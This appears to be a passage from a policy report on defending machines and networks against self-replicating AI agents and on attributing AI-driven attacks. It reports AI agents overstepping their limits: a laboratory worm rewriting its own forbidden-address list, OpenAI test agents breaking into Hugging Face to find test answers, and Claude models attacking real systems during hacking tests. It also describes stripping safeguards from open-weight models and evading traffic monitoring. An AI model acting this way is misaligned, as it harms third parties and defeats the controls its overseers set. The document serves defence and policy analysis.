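Suppose a water company needs nine months to replace vulnerable equipment, and open models will gain a dangerous ability in four months. The company would be exposed for five months. A rule that delayed the open models by three months would cut this to two, and so would finishing the work three months sooner. The new equipment would keep protecting the company against later models after the delay ran out, which is a good reason to put preparation first in cybersecurity. The case for preparing first is weaker in biology. If a vaccine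 takes two years, a four-month warning leaves 20 months without one, so keeping the most dangerous knowledge out of published weights would be worth much more than it would be in cybersecurity.

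## Defending machines, networks and accounts

A replicator would meet defences as it looked for a host, broke in, moved its files and started running. In the growth formula, R = s × L / T, a defence can lower the chance that a copying attempt succeeds (s), shorten the life of a copy (L) or lengthen each attempt (T). It can also reduce the number of hosts within reach, which limits the final size of the population. The table lists the main defences in the order a replicator would meet them. All work whichever country or company the model came from, though some affect only one type of replicator.

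| Defence | Effect on spread | Replicators affected | Cost and who pays | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer exposed devices | Fewer hosts, longer T | All that break in | A few hours of the owner's time, or safer default settings from the maker | People forget about old devices |
| Faster patching | Lower s | All that break in | Fixes from the software maker; testing and downtime for the owner | No fix exists, or nobody installs it |
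| Separated networks | Fewer hosts within reach, longer T | All that break in | Planning and upkeep for the organisation | One administrator's password opens every part |
| Watching transfers and traffic | Shorter L | Mainly weight-based | Equipment and staff for the organisation or internet provider | Slow transfers and downloads from public sites |
| Watching processor use | Shorter L | Weight-based | Little for a cloud customer; impractical for most households | Ordinary AI work looks the same |
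| Protecting and revoking access keys | Shorter L, lower s | API-based | Some administration for the account holder, who may also owe the thief's bill | The replicator finds another key or supplier |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | Lower s, longer T | Those that rent machines | Staff and lost sales for the provider; delays for honest customers | The replicator uses a real customer's account |

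### Taking devices off the open internet

A replicator cannot break into a machine it cannot contact, however good it is at hacking. Owners can close a debugging port, put remote logins behind a private network or add a password to a model server, often in an afternoon.

How much this slows a replicator depends on how much of its time goes to finding new machines. On cheap TV boxes, setting up the model could take 71 to 150 hours, while finding another box with an open port might take minutes. Closing half of those ports would barely slow growth, but the population would stop growing one doubling earlier, at half the size. If a replicator instead needs a week to find each suitable server, halving the number of such servers would stretch the search to about two weeks and cut R roughly in half.

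Defenders should now keep software for running AI models off the internet too. Google counted 212 flaws that researchers disclosed in 2026 in such programs, including Ollama, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Nearly a quarter came from interfaces that needed no login, or from errors that let an outsider send requests through the server. Attackers could use these flaws to take over the server's processors or copy its models, though Google has confirmed attacks on only a handful of flaws in AI software of any kind.

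### Patching before attackers use the flaw

When a software company publishes a fix, attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new. Security researchers call a flaw a zero-day if attackers use it before a fix exists, and an n-day if it is already public.

Google knows of 141 flaws that attackers exploited between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly average rose from about 10.6 to 17.6. Zero-days rose from an average of 8 a month to 11, so by subtraction n-days rose from roughly 2.6 to 6.6. Google suggests that attackers may be using AI to study fixes and published attack code.

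These numbers are so small that one busy group can change a month's total, as Google warns in ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports that zero-days jumped to 22 in August. Without August, the 2026 average would be about 9.4 a month, only slightly above the 2025 level.

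The number of disclosed flaws is a poor measure of danger. It rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, but attackers exploited only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026. Automatic numbering also inflates the total. ilSoftware.it's *L'AI sta raddoppiando le falle software scoperte* cites about 5,000 entries for the Linux kernel, none of which Google saw attackers use as a zero-day.

Individual cases are better evidence of how little time owners have. An AI agent from Hacktron found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers exploited it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups did so within seven. IT-Administrator's *Google warnt* reports that attackers used two flaws in PaperCut print servers against hundreds of organisations four days after the flaws became known, probably with the help of a language model. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive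 Computer Worms* reports that, in the laboratory, the Toronto worm took full control of machines with newly disclosed flaws in 41 of 67 attempts.

If an attacker exploits a flaw four days after it is disclosed, a company that installs fixes once a month would have installed the fix in time in only about 13% of cases, and one that installs them weekly in 57%. Both figures assume that the fix is available at once and that disclosures fall at random between updates. Few companies can install every fix daily without breaking something, but attackers use so few flaws that companies can start with those already under attack and those in equipment that faces the internet. Firewalls, remote-access gateways and similar devices accounted for 14% of exploited flaws in 2026. Installing a fix doesn't remove an attacker who is already inside. Charles Carmakal of Mandiant advised owners of Citrix's NetScaler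 gateway devices to look for signs of a break-in before installing the update.

Defenders have some successes with AI too. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first zero-day attack code that Google believes an attacker developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented this by finding the flaw first. The public figures probably leave out many other successes, because cloud companies often don't announce it when they fix flaws that AI found on their own servers. Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam infers from the modest rise in zero-days that current models are better at exploiting known flaws than at finding important new ones. He thinks it less likely that attackers are finding many new flaws in secret.

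deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, expects AI to make code harder to exploit than ever in the end, after a "critical window of risk". deSouza is Google Cloud's chief operating officer and sells security products, but the prediction is plausible. AI is already helping defenders find flaws, and half of those it probably found would let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of other flaws. There is much less evidence that owners install fixes any faster. Few owners of the outdated Ollama servers that Xu and colleagues tracked had upgraded by the end of the study. For owners like these, a faster search for flaws could make things worse, since every disclosure helps attackers as well.

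### Separating parts of a network

The Toronto worm spread on a flat network, where every machine could contact every other. The researchers call this a worst case. If they had divided the 33 machines into three groups of 11, with no connections between groups, the worm could have spread from one infected machine to at most ten others. Real groups usually need some connections, so a worm could still cross, but it would first have to find a machine connected to another group, which lengthens T.

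Separation can also stop infected machines from reaching a model. Only five machines in the Toronto network had suitable graphics processors, so copies on the others relied on a model elsewhere. Blocking printers, cameras and office computers from contacting the five machines would leave many of those copies unable to plan an attack.

The equipment that enforces such a rule must be outside the worm's control. The Toronto researchers wrote a list of forbidden addresses into the worm's code, and the worm found the list and rewrote it without being told to, according to Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks*. Separate controls on the virtual network kept the worm in the laboratory. A worm could change a firewall program on a machine it controls just as easily as it changed the list.

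Reused passwords are the most common weakness in this defence. The Toronto worm tried the passwords it found on one machine against others, so an administrator who uses one password everywhere could undo months of work. The researchers recommend checking identity on every request, even those from inside the network. This is expensive for organisations with old equipment, some of which may not support it.

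### Noticing a model that moves or runs

A weight-based replicator has to get gigabytes of weights onto a new host. Experts told Live Science that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably create a lot of suspicious traffic. An office whose computers rarely exchange more than a few hundred megabytes could set an alarm for transfers above 5 gigabytes. Backups and video files would also trigger the alarm, and somebody would have to check each time.

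New hosts could instead download the weights from an outside site, as Tom's Hardware notes. This would look like a student downloading a model on a university network, but it would be very unusual on a dentist's reception computer. The dental practice could block public model sites on that computer with almost no downside.

A model split across several devices also creates traffic whenever it runs, because the parts have to pass results to one another. The volume might be modest at 0.39 tokens a second, depending on how the replicator divides the model, although Tom's Hardware expects a tremendous amount. The pattern could be a better clue than the volume, because a TV box normally contacts a few video services and wouldn't exchange data all day with 14 other TV boxes. An internet provider could see this traffic if the boxes were in different homes, but not if they were all on one local network.

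Unusual processor use is easiest to notice where somebody pays for processors by the hour. A cloud customer can set an alert for any graphics processor that runs overnight or in a country where the company has no staff. Unusual use is harder to notice in a laboratory that trains models all day, or on a TV box, which has no usage gauge that its owner would check. A replicator could also make itself harder to notice by using only part of a processor's capacity, but this would slow each copying attempt.

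The Toronto worm also contacted its other copies through unusual ports, added its own login keys to machines and reused stolen passwords in a regular pattern. Defenders can search for all of these signs now, but the researchers warn that a criminal's version could delete logs or imitate normal traffic.

### Whether attackers will stay noisy

Anthropic and Google both describe a trade-off between stealth and speed, but for different reasons. In Anthropic's study, it comes from the size of the weights. A replicator could try to avoid attention by spreading the transfer of a 13-gigabyte model over a week, which would take less than 0.2 megabits a second, far less than a video call. But T would rise from about 74 hours, including a three-hour transfer, to about 239 hours, so its copies would have to last more than three times as long for R to stay the same.

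Monitoring can slow a replicator without catching it, if the replicator spreads more slowly to stay hidden. Where nobody is watching, as is usual in homes, it can spread at full speed without increasing its risk of being caught.

Google describes tools that human attackers use today, including ARTEX, an open-source program in which several AI agents plan and carry out a break-in. The FBI warned in November 2026 that attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August. Such tools leave recognisable traffic and code, according to Help Net Security. Google has written detection rules for ARTEX but expects detection to become harder.

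Google also expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*. In September it had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets, but by November it had found exploit_agent. Its forecast is therefore worth taking seriously, even though Google sells defences against such attacks.

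Attackers' tools may not stay as careless as they are today for long. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group that used AI to rebuild and redeploy its tools automatically whenever security products detected them. Software that looks for known files would have to catch each new version separately. Alarms for unusual behaviour, such as a reception computer scanning the whole network at night, would remain useful for longer.

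The cost of moving weights will probably last longer too, but it will shrink as smaller models improve, and API-based replicators never pay it.

### Keys, refusals and customer checks

Refusals and account bans work because users reach the model through a commercial provider. A replicator that runs an open-weight model on captured machines sends its requests from one infected machine to another, where no AI company can read or stop them. The model might refuse, but whoever releases the replicator can alter the weights first. Chris Canal told Engadget that there is no robust way yet to prevent an open-weight model from acting as a worm. His company, working with the research group FAR.AI, found that almost any published method for removing safeguards succeeded.

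An API-based replicator's attempt can fail if the model refuses a request. The provider can also ban the account, which can stop every copy that uses it, and could search its records for other accounts that send the same instructions.

Companies that hold model access keys can make this kind of replicator much less successful by revoking stolen keys quickly. Suppose each attempt to find new access and start a copy takes two days, and half the attempts succeed. If each stolen key works for 30 days before the owner notices the bill, R is 7.5. If an alert leads the owner to revoke the key within a day, R falls to 0.25. This assumes each copy has one key. A copy with several keys from different companies would last longer.

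Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Google found a server managing more than 23,800 stolen passwords, keys and other secrets, some of them for AI services. Even quick revocation can come too late to avoid a large bill. One botnet made millions of calls in about 24 hours before the owner revoked its access. A daily spending limit works immediately, even when nobody is available to respond.

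Companies should set that limit with the AI provider as well as in their own software. Many share one account among their staff through a gateway such as LiteLLM, which gives each user a restricted key. IT-Administrator describes an attacker who used a flaw in LiteLLM to turn restricted keys into full administrator access. With that access, the attacker could have raised any limit set in the gateway, but not one set with the provider.

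Cloud companies could make it harder for a replicator to rent machines by checking who their customers are. A provider could ask new customers for proof of identity before they rent dozens of powerful processors, and this would barely affect someone renting a small website. AISI found in 2025 that models had more trouble keeping access to computing than obtaining it, so repeated checks may work better than a single check at the start. But a human accomplice could pass them. In a case Mandiant investigated in 2026, the attacker ran AI agents from a victim's hacked cloud account, so the provider would have found an honest customer if it had checked the account holder's identity. Still, Google says the cost of models and computing is one of the main barriers for attackers, so even imperfect controls on access could make attacks less profitable.

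### Cheap consumer devices

Suppose a TV box in Lyon helps to attack a hospital in Toronto. The owner might notice, at most, that films take longer to load. The maker sold the box for $55 and has no further income to pay for updates. The hospital suffers the damage, but it has no contract with the owner or the maker and couldn't switch the box off even if it knew where it was.

TechRadar reports that Anthropic is also concerned about newer products with built-in AI chips, such as security cameras and video-conferencing equipment. A model would run faster on these than on a TV box, which would reduce T.

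The internet provider is the only company that both has a relationship with the owner and can observe the traffic. Anthropic suggests that providers tell customers about an infection and limit them to a short list of safe sites until they deal with it. Engadget says that providers used this method very effectively against Mirai.

Providers would have more time to respond than they had with older worms. Nairametrics' *Anthropic warns AI could self-replicate on smart TVs, ovens within months* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that a replicator would take one to two days to reach another host. If providers cut off infected homes within a day on average, R could not exceed 1, even if every copying attempt succeeded. Detecting an infection that quickly would be difficult, particularly if it used little bandwidth.

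Internet providers that disconnected infected homes would have to pay for detection equipment and for staff to answer calls from annoyed customers, some of whom would have no infection. They would gain little, because most victims would be other companies' customers. A provider that acted alone might also lose business to one that left infected homes connected, so governments may need to require all providers to disconnect them, with exceptions for emergency calls and medical devices.

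### What device-security law requires

Britain has banned easily guessable default passwords on smart devices since April 2024, under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act. Manufacturers must also publish a contact for reporting flaws and state how long they will provide security updates, but the law doesn't set a minimum period. An attacker could still get into a device with a good password through an open debugging port.

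The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act goes further and takes effect in stages. Under the act as adopted in 2024, makers of connected products have had to report certain problems since 11 September 2026. When they learn that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, they must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send more detail within 72 hours. This also applies to products already on sale.

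The main duties begin on 11 December 2027. Makers will then have to sell products without known exploitable flaws and with secure default settings, and provide security updates for as long as the product is expected to be in use, normally at least five years. Fines for breaking the main requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Until then, many of the same devices are covered by EU rules for wireless equipment, which have included some security requirements since August 2025.

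The act should reduce the number of exposed devices and increase the number that receive fixes, but slowly. Products that reach the EU market before December 2027 are exempt from the main duties unless the maker substantially changes them, so a TV box sold in 2027 could still be in use without updates in the 2030s. Off-brand makers are the least likely to comply, and when a buyer orders a box directly from a foreign seller, authorities may struggle to find anyone to fine. The law doesn't directly protect people outside the EU, although a maker that sells the same box worldwide might improve it for everyone.

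### Where to start

A small organisation without security staff should begin with measures that keep working when nobody is paying attention:

1. Take remote logins, old devices and model servers off the open internet. This costs almost nothing and protects against flaws that have no fix yet.
2. Turn on automatic updates, and replace firewalls and remote-access equipment that no longer receive them. Attackers often target this equipment, and some now need only days.
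3. Use a different password for every account, with a second login step for administrators. Stolen passwords let attackers into machines that have every update.
4. Set daily spending limits on AI and cloud accounts. A thief can run up a very large bill before anyone reads an alert.
5. Put televisions, cameras and visitors on a separate network. It takes more effort than a spending limit, but most office routers can do it.
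6. Pay an outside company to watch for unusual traffic and processor use. This comes last because it costs money every month and is of little use unless somebody responds to the alarms.

A national agency can act on millions of devices whose owners will never read security advice, so its order should be different:

1. Scan the country's internet addresses for exposed devices and model servers, and have providers warn the owners. This can start immediately, and it would also improve the estimate of how many hosts a replicator could use.
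2. Agree on quarantine rules with internet providers before an outbreak. Few other measures work on insecure devices that are already in people's homes.
3. Pay for AI-assisted testing and repairs at hospitals, water companies and similar organisations. Anthropic has tried the testing part with the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, but old equipment may cost far more to repair than to test.
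4. Enforce device-security law against importers and online marketplaces. It could do more than any other measure in the long run, but most of the benefit will arrive only as people replace their devices.
5. Help AI companies, cloud providers and banks share reports of stolen keys and suspicious customers. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* (2026) quotes advice from Anthropic's researchers to prepare for a world where replicators are "here to stay". The ones that buy or steal access will be easier to limit if a ban at one company leads to checks at the others.

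## Working out which model acted and who is responsible

Attribution means establishing which model carried out an attack, who built it, who ran it and who is responsible. Defenders can patch a flaw without knowing any of this, but police need a suspect before they can charge anyone, and a government that punishes the wrong country may start a conflict.

### Five questions

A headline that blames "Chinese AI" for an attack could mean that a Chinese company trained the model, that a Chinese speaker ran it, or that the Chinese government ordered the attack. An analyst can distinguish these possibilities by asking five questions. The table shows the answers for the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was testing.

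| Question | Evidence that helps | Answer for the Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Which model acted? | Recovered weights, fingerprints, an AI company's logs | Mainly an unreleased research model; GPT-5.6 Sol also took part |
| Who trained or modified it? | Tests of ancestry, pages on model-sharing sites | OpenAI |
| Who launched it, and with what instruction? | Prompts, session transcripts, account and payment records | OpenAI, which had set the agents hacking tests |
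| Does anyone still direct it? | Incoming orders, changes of task, behaviour after disconnection | Nobody directed the break-in, by OpenAI's account |
| Which person or state answers for it? | Contracts, funding, official orders, legal duties | OpenAI acknowledged its models' role; its legal liability is unsettled |

Investigators have to work out separately which model acted, who ran it, whether that person still controlled it, and who is liable. An investigator who recognises a model as a version of Qwen still has more than 100,000 derivatives to consider. The operator could have downloaded the derivative from a public page and may never have met the person who made it. An operator can also lose control of an agent, as Robert Morris lost control of his worm in 1988. Somebody may still be liable for starting the agent, or for leaving it running after a warning.

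Investigators can also learn what an operator did before they learn who the operator is. In Operation Snowball, the recovered transcripts recorded what the operator typed, but nobody has publicly named the operator.

### How Hugging Face learned who had attacked it

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intruder that carried out many thousands of actions through short-lived computing environments. The company used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and concluded that an autonomous agent system had run the whole attack. The company did not know which model the agents used, or whether that model was a closed one with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight one.

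OpenAI's technical report, published in August, gives the dates on which the two companies' investigations came together.

| Date in July 2026 | Event | What the defenders could know |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 | Agents broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face could observe the intruder's actions; OpenAI had not connected its tests with them |
| 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion | The attacker was an AI agent system, but its model and operator were unknown |
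| 17 | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data | OpenAI was asking as a possible victim |
| 19 | An alert led OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems | Its agents were misbehaving, with no sign yet of a link to Hugging Face |
| 20 | The companies compared their evidence | The two investigations probably concerned the same attack |
| 21 | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible | The public knew the developer and the operator |

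The comparison on 20 July produced three matches that together would be hard to explain by coincidence. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in files that its agents had stored in somebody else's account on an outside service, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the same account and the hostname of an OpenAI machine. The credentials or the hostname alone would have been weaker evidence. The agents had found some credentials in public, where another intruder could have found them too, and an outsider who had hacked OpenAI might have left the same hostname.

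Hugging Face had one early clue to the motive. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that the intruder looked at cybersecurity datasets and ignored data a criminal could sell. This made ordinary theft less likely, but a spy might also have wanted those datasets. It would have been hard to guess the real explanation, which was that agents were looking for the answers to a test.

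The companies first gave different accounts of how the break-in began. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, OpenAI described stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw, while Hugging Face described a malicious dataset. The later report includes all three, so each company probably described the part it could observe best.

*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) reports that on 30 July Hugging Face corrected what it had said about outside parties. The agents had used a testing program in the attack that an unknown third party had put online under the name CyberGym. The maintainers of the test that OpenAI was running had not taken part, which shows why a name in a log is a poor basis for an accusation.

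This case was unusually easy to attribute because the developer was also the operator, had kept records, and contacted the victim as soon as it found a connection. Even so, about ten days passed between the intrusion and the public attribution. If a criminal had run an open-weight model on hacked machines, Hugging Face would have had no second company to compare records with.

### What logs and recovered files can show

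Logs from the attacked machines are usually the first evidence available. They can show when each command arrived, which account sent it, and whether the intruder worked in many places at once, faster than any person could. They are good evidence that an agent was involved but much weaker evidence of which model it used, because several models could have issued the same commands.

Files that an agent leaves behind can reveal more, because a prompt may contain the operator's instruction and the harness may include the name of the model it calls. But a criminal can easily fake these files, and comments in Russian could come from a Russian programmer or from someone posing as one. Asking a captured model to identify itself is also unreliable, since a model trained on another's outputs may give the other model's name.

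Investigators normally compare such evidence with what they know about established groups. *AURA* (Rani and Shukla, 2025) lists the usual evidence, including methods, malware, tools and the timing of a campaign. It says incomplete trails, deliberate deception and similar behaviour by different groups make attribution difficult. If ten groups adopt the same model and harness, their attacks will probably look more alike.

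AURA is an AI system that automates the comparison. It outputs a named attacker and a written justification, and Rani and Shukla define that attacker as one of a fixed set of known attackers. A tool built this way could give a persuasive but wrong answer when the attacker is new or when no group directed the agent. Analysts who use such a tool need to add "none of these" to the possible answers.

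It is particularly hard to tell whether anyone still directs an agent. New orders from a command server are strong evidence of an operator, and activity that stops every night in one time zone is weaker evidence. A change of method no longer reliably suggests that a person has stepped in, since the agent in Operation Snowball wrote a new tool without being asked. An agent that receives no orders may still have an operator who is waiting.

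### Identifying a model from its weights or answers

If investigators recover a model's files, they can start by calculating a checksum, a short code that depends on every bit of a file. If the code matches that of a published file, the two files are almost certainly identical. Changing a single weight produces a different code, so investigators cannot use a checksum to identify a modified copy.

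Researchers have developed fingerprints to recognise modified models. A developer can embed one before release, for example by training the model to give an unusual answer to a secret prompt. Others use characteristics the model already has, so they suit models that are already public.

Some embedded fingerprints are easy to remove. In tests reported in *EverTracer* (2025), researchers trained fingerprinted models further on 6,000, 15,000 or 52,000 ordinary instruction examples. Detection fell to nearly 0% for one existing method, and to 0% in some conditions for another. Anyone customising a model might do this much training without meaning to hide its origin.

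Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, obtained better results without embedding anything. They searched for prompts that make a base model consistently more likely to output some words than others, then checked whether suspect models showed the same pattern. In tests on five base models and about 700 modified or compressed versions, they matched a high share of the versions to their base models, with a false-positive rate near zero. An investigator using this method has to send prompts to the suspect model, so a log of past commands is not enough.

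A fingerprint can also fail on models whose safety training has been broken. These cases matter most because criminals can easily obtain such models. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a model by the pattern associated with refusing, which it finds by comparing the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests. The method identified the origins of 76 derivatives with high accuracy and usually still worked after further training, compression or merging with other models, but it was vulnerable to changes that break safety training.

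According to Vasilakos (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, fingerprints based on a model's weights can be lost when someone transforms the model, and those based on its internal representations can make unrelated models look similar. His own method, TrFP, follows how a model's computation develops as it processes an input. It distinguished related models from unrelated ones after every kind of modification he tried, including deliberate attempts to defeat it. This is promising, but he designed both the method and the tests, and a criminal may modify a model in a way he didn't test.

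Even when a fingerprint has a low error rate, most of its matches can be false if investigators test too many candidates. Suppose a fingerprint detects a true ancestor 95% of the time and wrongly matches 0.5% of unrelated models, and one of 1,000 candidates is the ancestor. The test would produce about five false matches, so any given match would have only a 16% chance of being correct. With 20 candidates, including the ancestor, the chance would rise to about 91%. Because most derivatives descend from a few families, investigators should compare a suspect with those families before trying every model on Hugging Face.

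### Company records and payment trails

An AI company that runs a model on its own servers can have much better evidence than the victim. It may hold the prompts, the model's replies, and the customer's payment details and login IP addresses. A developer has no such records when someone runs its open-weight model on private hardware.

A company can find incidents involving its models only if it searches the right records. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests. It missed a fourth, from January 2026, and discovered it in August while collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using software to flag 9.2 million for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. It gives more reason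 for confidence than the first search, though it relied on one of Anthropic's own models.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of why the models acted. In July it said Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. It later said it should not have made such a strong claim based only on what the model wrote about its beliefs. When researchers replayed part of one incident with clearer signs that the targets were real, Claude Mythos 5 continued its attack and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A transcript of a model's reasoning is therefore weak evidence of its aim, even when the record of its actions is complete.

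Payment and account records can lead investigators to another victim rather than the attacker. If a thief uses a company's stolen AI key, the records will list that company as the customer. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI (2026) found that its agents had used four accounts on four outside services, including one to relay traffic and stage files and another to store data. An investigator who stopped at the names on those accounts could have accused four people or organisations that had nothing to do with the attack.

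The next step is to find out how the intruder obtained the account. Login addresses, earlier purchases and messages to a reseller may lead to the operator, but companies in different countries may hold these records, and a formal request for evidence from abroad can take months. By then, a small hosting company may have deleted its logs.

### Identifiers for agents

Some researchers want agents to carry identification so that investigators don't have to work out their identity afterwards. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving each running instance of an AI system an identifier linked to information about it, such as its developer and any past incidents. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes credentials that show which person authorised an agent and what it may do. Both build on the idea behind digital certificates, which websites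 use to prove who runs them.

With such a system, a shop whose website received 10,000 strange orders from an agent could contact the agent's operator within minutes. The system would help most with accidents caused by operators who have nothing to hide. If every request from OpenAI's test agents had carried a valid identifier, Hugging Face could have contacted OpenAI days earlier.

A criminal would remove an agent's identifier or steal somebody else's. An agent that had escaped its operator's control might also drop its identifier, much as the Toronto worm rewrote the list of addresses it was supposed to avoid. Equipment outside the agent's control could add the identifier, but if the agent found a route around that equipment, its traffic would carry none. Websites could refuse all unidentified agents, but they would struggle to tell an agent from a person using a browser, and a strict rule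 would burden small developers. Identifiers are therefore more useful for ruling out honest operators in an investigation than for finding dishonest ones.

### Outages that no rogue AI caused

Investigators need evidence that an AI model acted before they ask which one did. On 12 November 2026, some of Microsoft's services failed. The next day, the payroll software company Workday reportedly had an outage, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide. On 16 November, United Airlines and the bank JPMorgan Chase had problems.

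That evening the Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, appeared on Fox News. Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026) reports that he saw a 98% chance that the outages were not a cyberattack, and called the incidents unrelated. He also repeated a theory from an unnamed contact in the technology industry, who blamed "SI" (short for superintelligence, the administration's term for AI) for rewriting code in old systems that could not keep up with it. The theory was about careless use of AI, but listeners could easily take it as a claim that AI had attacked the country.

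Better evidence was already available. The day before, officials had said that FAA staff were examining routers in a contractor's laboratory and that there was no sign of a cyberattack, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. Work at a remote site in Arkansas seemed to have flooded the network with data. Old equipment was receiving 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds and became unstable. The instability affected 17 of the 22 centres that control long-distance air traffic.

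MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) reports that on 1 December the head of the FAA blamed the ground stop on a bad router installation combined with a flaw in a fibre-optic line. For the other outages, IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports a software bug at JPMorgan and a technical problem at Microsoft, and no evidence of malicious AI in any of them. A bug could in principle come from AI-written code, so JPMorgan's explanation does less to rule out AI involvement than the FAA's.

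Some clusters of failures are bound to happen by chance, so a run of them in five days can look more suspicious than it is. If outages of this size occurred independently at an average of two a week (an invented figure), about 5% of weeks, or two or three a year, would have five or more.

People can agree on the immediate cause of a failure and still argue about who is responsible. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that L3Harris, the contractor that ran the network, blamed two incompatible types of router. L3Harris said it had asked the manufacturer for a software change. *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (Travel Noire, 2026) reports that Hewlett Packard Enterprise replied that it had received no such request. On 2 December, the Transportation Secretary asked for an independent investigation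 into L3Harris. An attack by an agent would involve more companies and probably more governments, so people could also work out how it happened long before they agreed on who was to blame.

### Why people suspected a state behind Mirai

Many observers suspected that a state was responsible when the Mirai botnet sent record amounts of traffic to its targets in autumn 2016. Attacks of that size seemed to require large resources, and the most famous one, against the internet company Dyn, came 18 days before the American presidential election.

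The authors were Paras Jha, Josiah White and Dalton Norman, three men aged 20 and 21 who pleaded guilty in December 2017. They had used attacks to gain an advantage in the business around servers for the video game Minecraft. Jha and White also ran a company that sold protection against such attacks. All three later used hijacked devices for advertising fraud.

Finding Mirai's authors did not establish who carried out the attack on Dyn, because one of them, Jha, had published the code about three weeks earlier and others had built their own botnets with it. He probably published it so that having the code would no longer incriminate him. In 2020 a person who had been a minor at the time of the attack pleaded guilty to taking part in it. According to the US Justice Department, the intended target was Sony's PlayStation gaming network.

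Published weights create the same gap between a tool's maker and its user. They also make the scale of an attack weaker evidence that a state was responsible, since a self-replicating model could use other people's devices, as the Mirai botnet did.

### An exercise with an unknown attacker

RAND has tested how policymakers might react when they don't know whether they are facing a state or an uncontrolled AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on a two-hour exercise run four times, starting in spring 2025. Across the four runs, 50 people played senior officials advising the US president, and 17 of them were current or former government officials or staff.

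In the first half of the exercise, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks had occurred around the world. The organisers did not say who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were still spreading.

Participants in every run discussed who was most likely responsible, and their preferred response depended heavily on the answer. If China was behind the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If it was a rogue agent, they wanted China's rapid help to secure networks. They thought it would be very difficult to mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation at the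 same time.

Uncertainty also made some participants favour more aggressive action, even if it would be disruptive, because they feared further attacks. They did identify some steps worth taking regardless of who was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that attackers might have compromised.

Four short exercises, played mostly by researchers, cannot predict what a real government would do. The organisers also made the task easier by supplying the correct answer after a week, whereas real officials might have to choose while two agencies disagreed and each had some evidence.

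### When a state is responsible

In 2001 the UN's International Law Commission completed articles that set out the main rules on when a state is responsible for an attack. Courts and governments rely on them widely, although they aren't a treaty. A state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs, such as its army and ministries, even when officials exceed their authority. It is also responsible for private people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control, and for conduct that it later adopts as its own.

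If an army's AI agent attacked the wrong country, most lawyers would probably treat the attack as the army's own conduct, as they would if a missile went off course. A private developer or criminal is harder to connect to a government. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States was not responsible for all the acts of the Nicaraguan rebels it had paid, trained and equipped, because responsibility required "effective control" over the operations in question. In 1999 a UN war crimes tribunal applied a looser test of "overall control" to organised armed groups. The International Court of Justice declined to adopt that test for state responsibility in 2007. Under either test, a government that only let a company publish a model's weights would not be responsible for a stranger's use of them in an attack.

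A state can still be at fault for failing to act. It must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate the rights of other states. This duty of due diligence is clearest in the Corfu Channel case of 1949, which arose after mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships and killed 44 sailors. The court never established who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and did not warn the ships.

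Governments disagree about how far this applies to computer networks. France, Germany and the Netherlands accept due diligence as a legal obligation there, while Britain, Israel and New Zealand have doubted that a specific binding rule exists yet. A UN group of experts endorsed a similar principle in 2015, but only as a voluntary norm. That norm concerns "internationally wrongful acts", which by definition are acts of states, so a government could argue that it doesn't cover an agent that no state directed.

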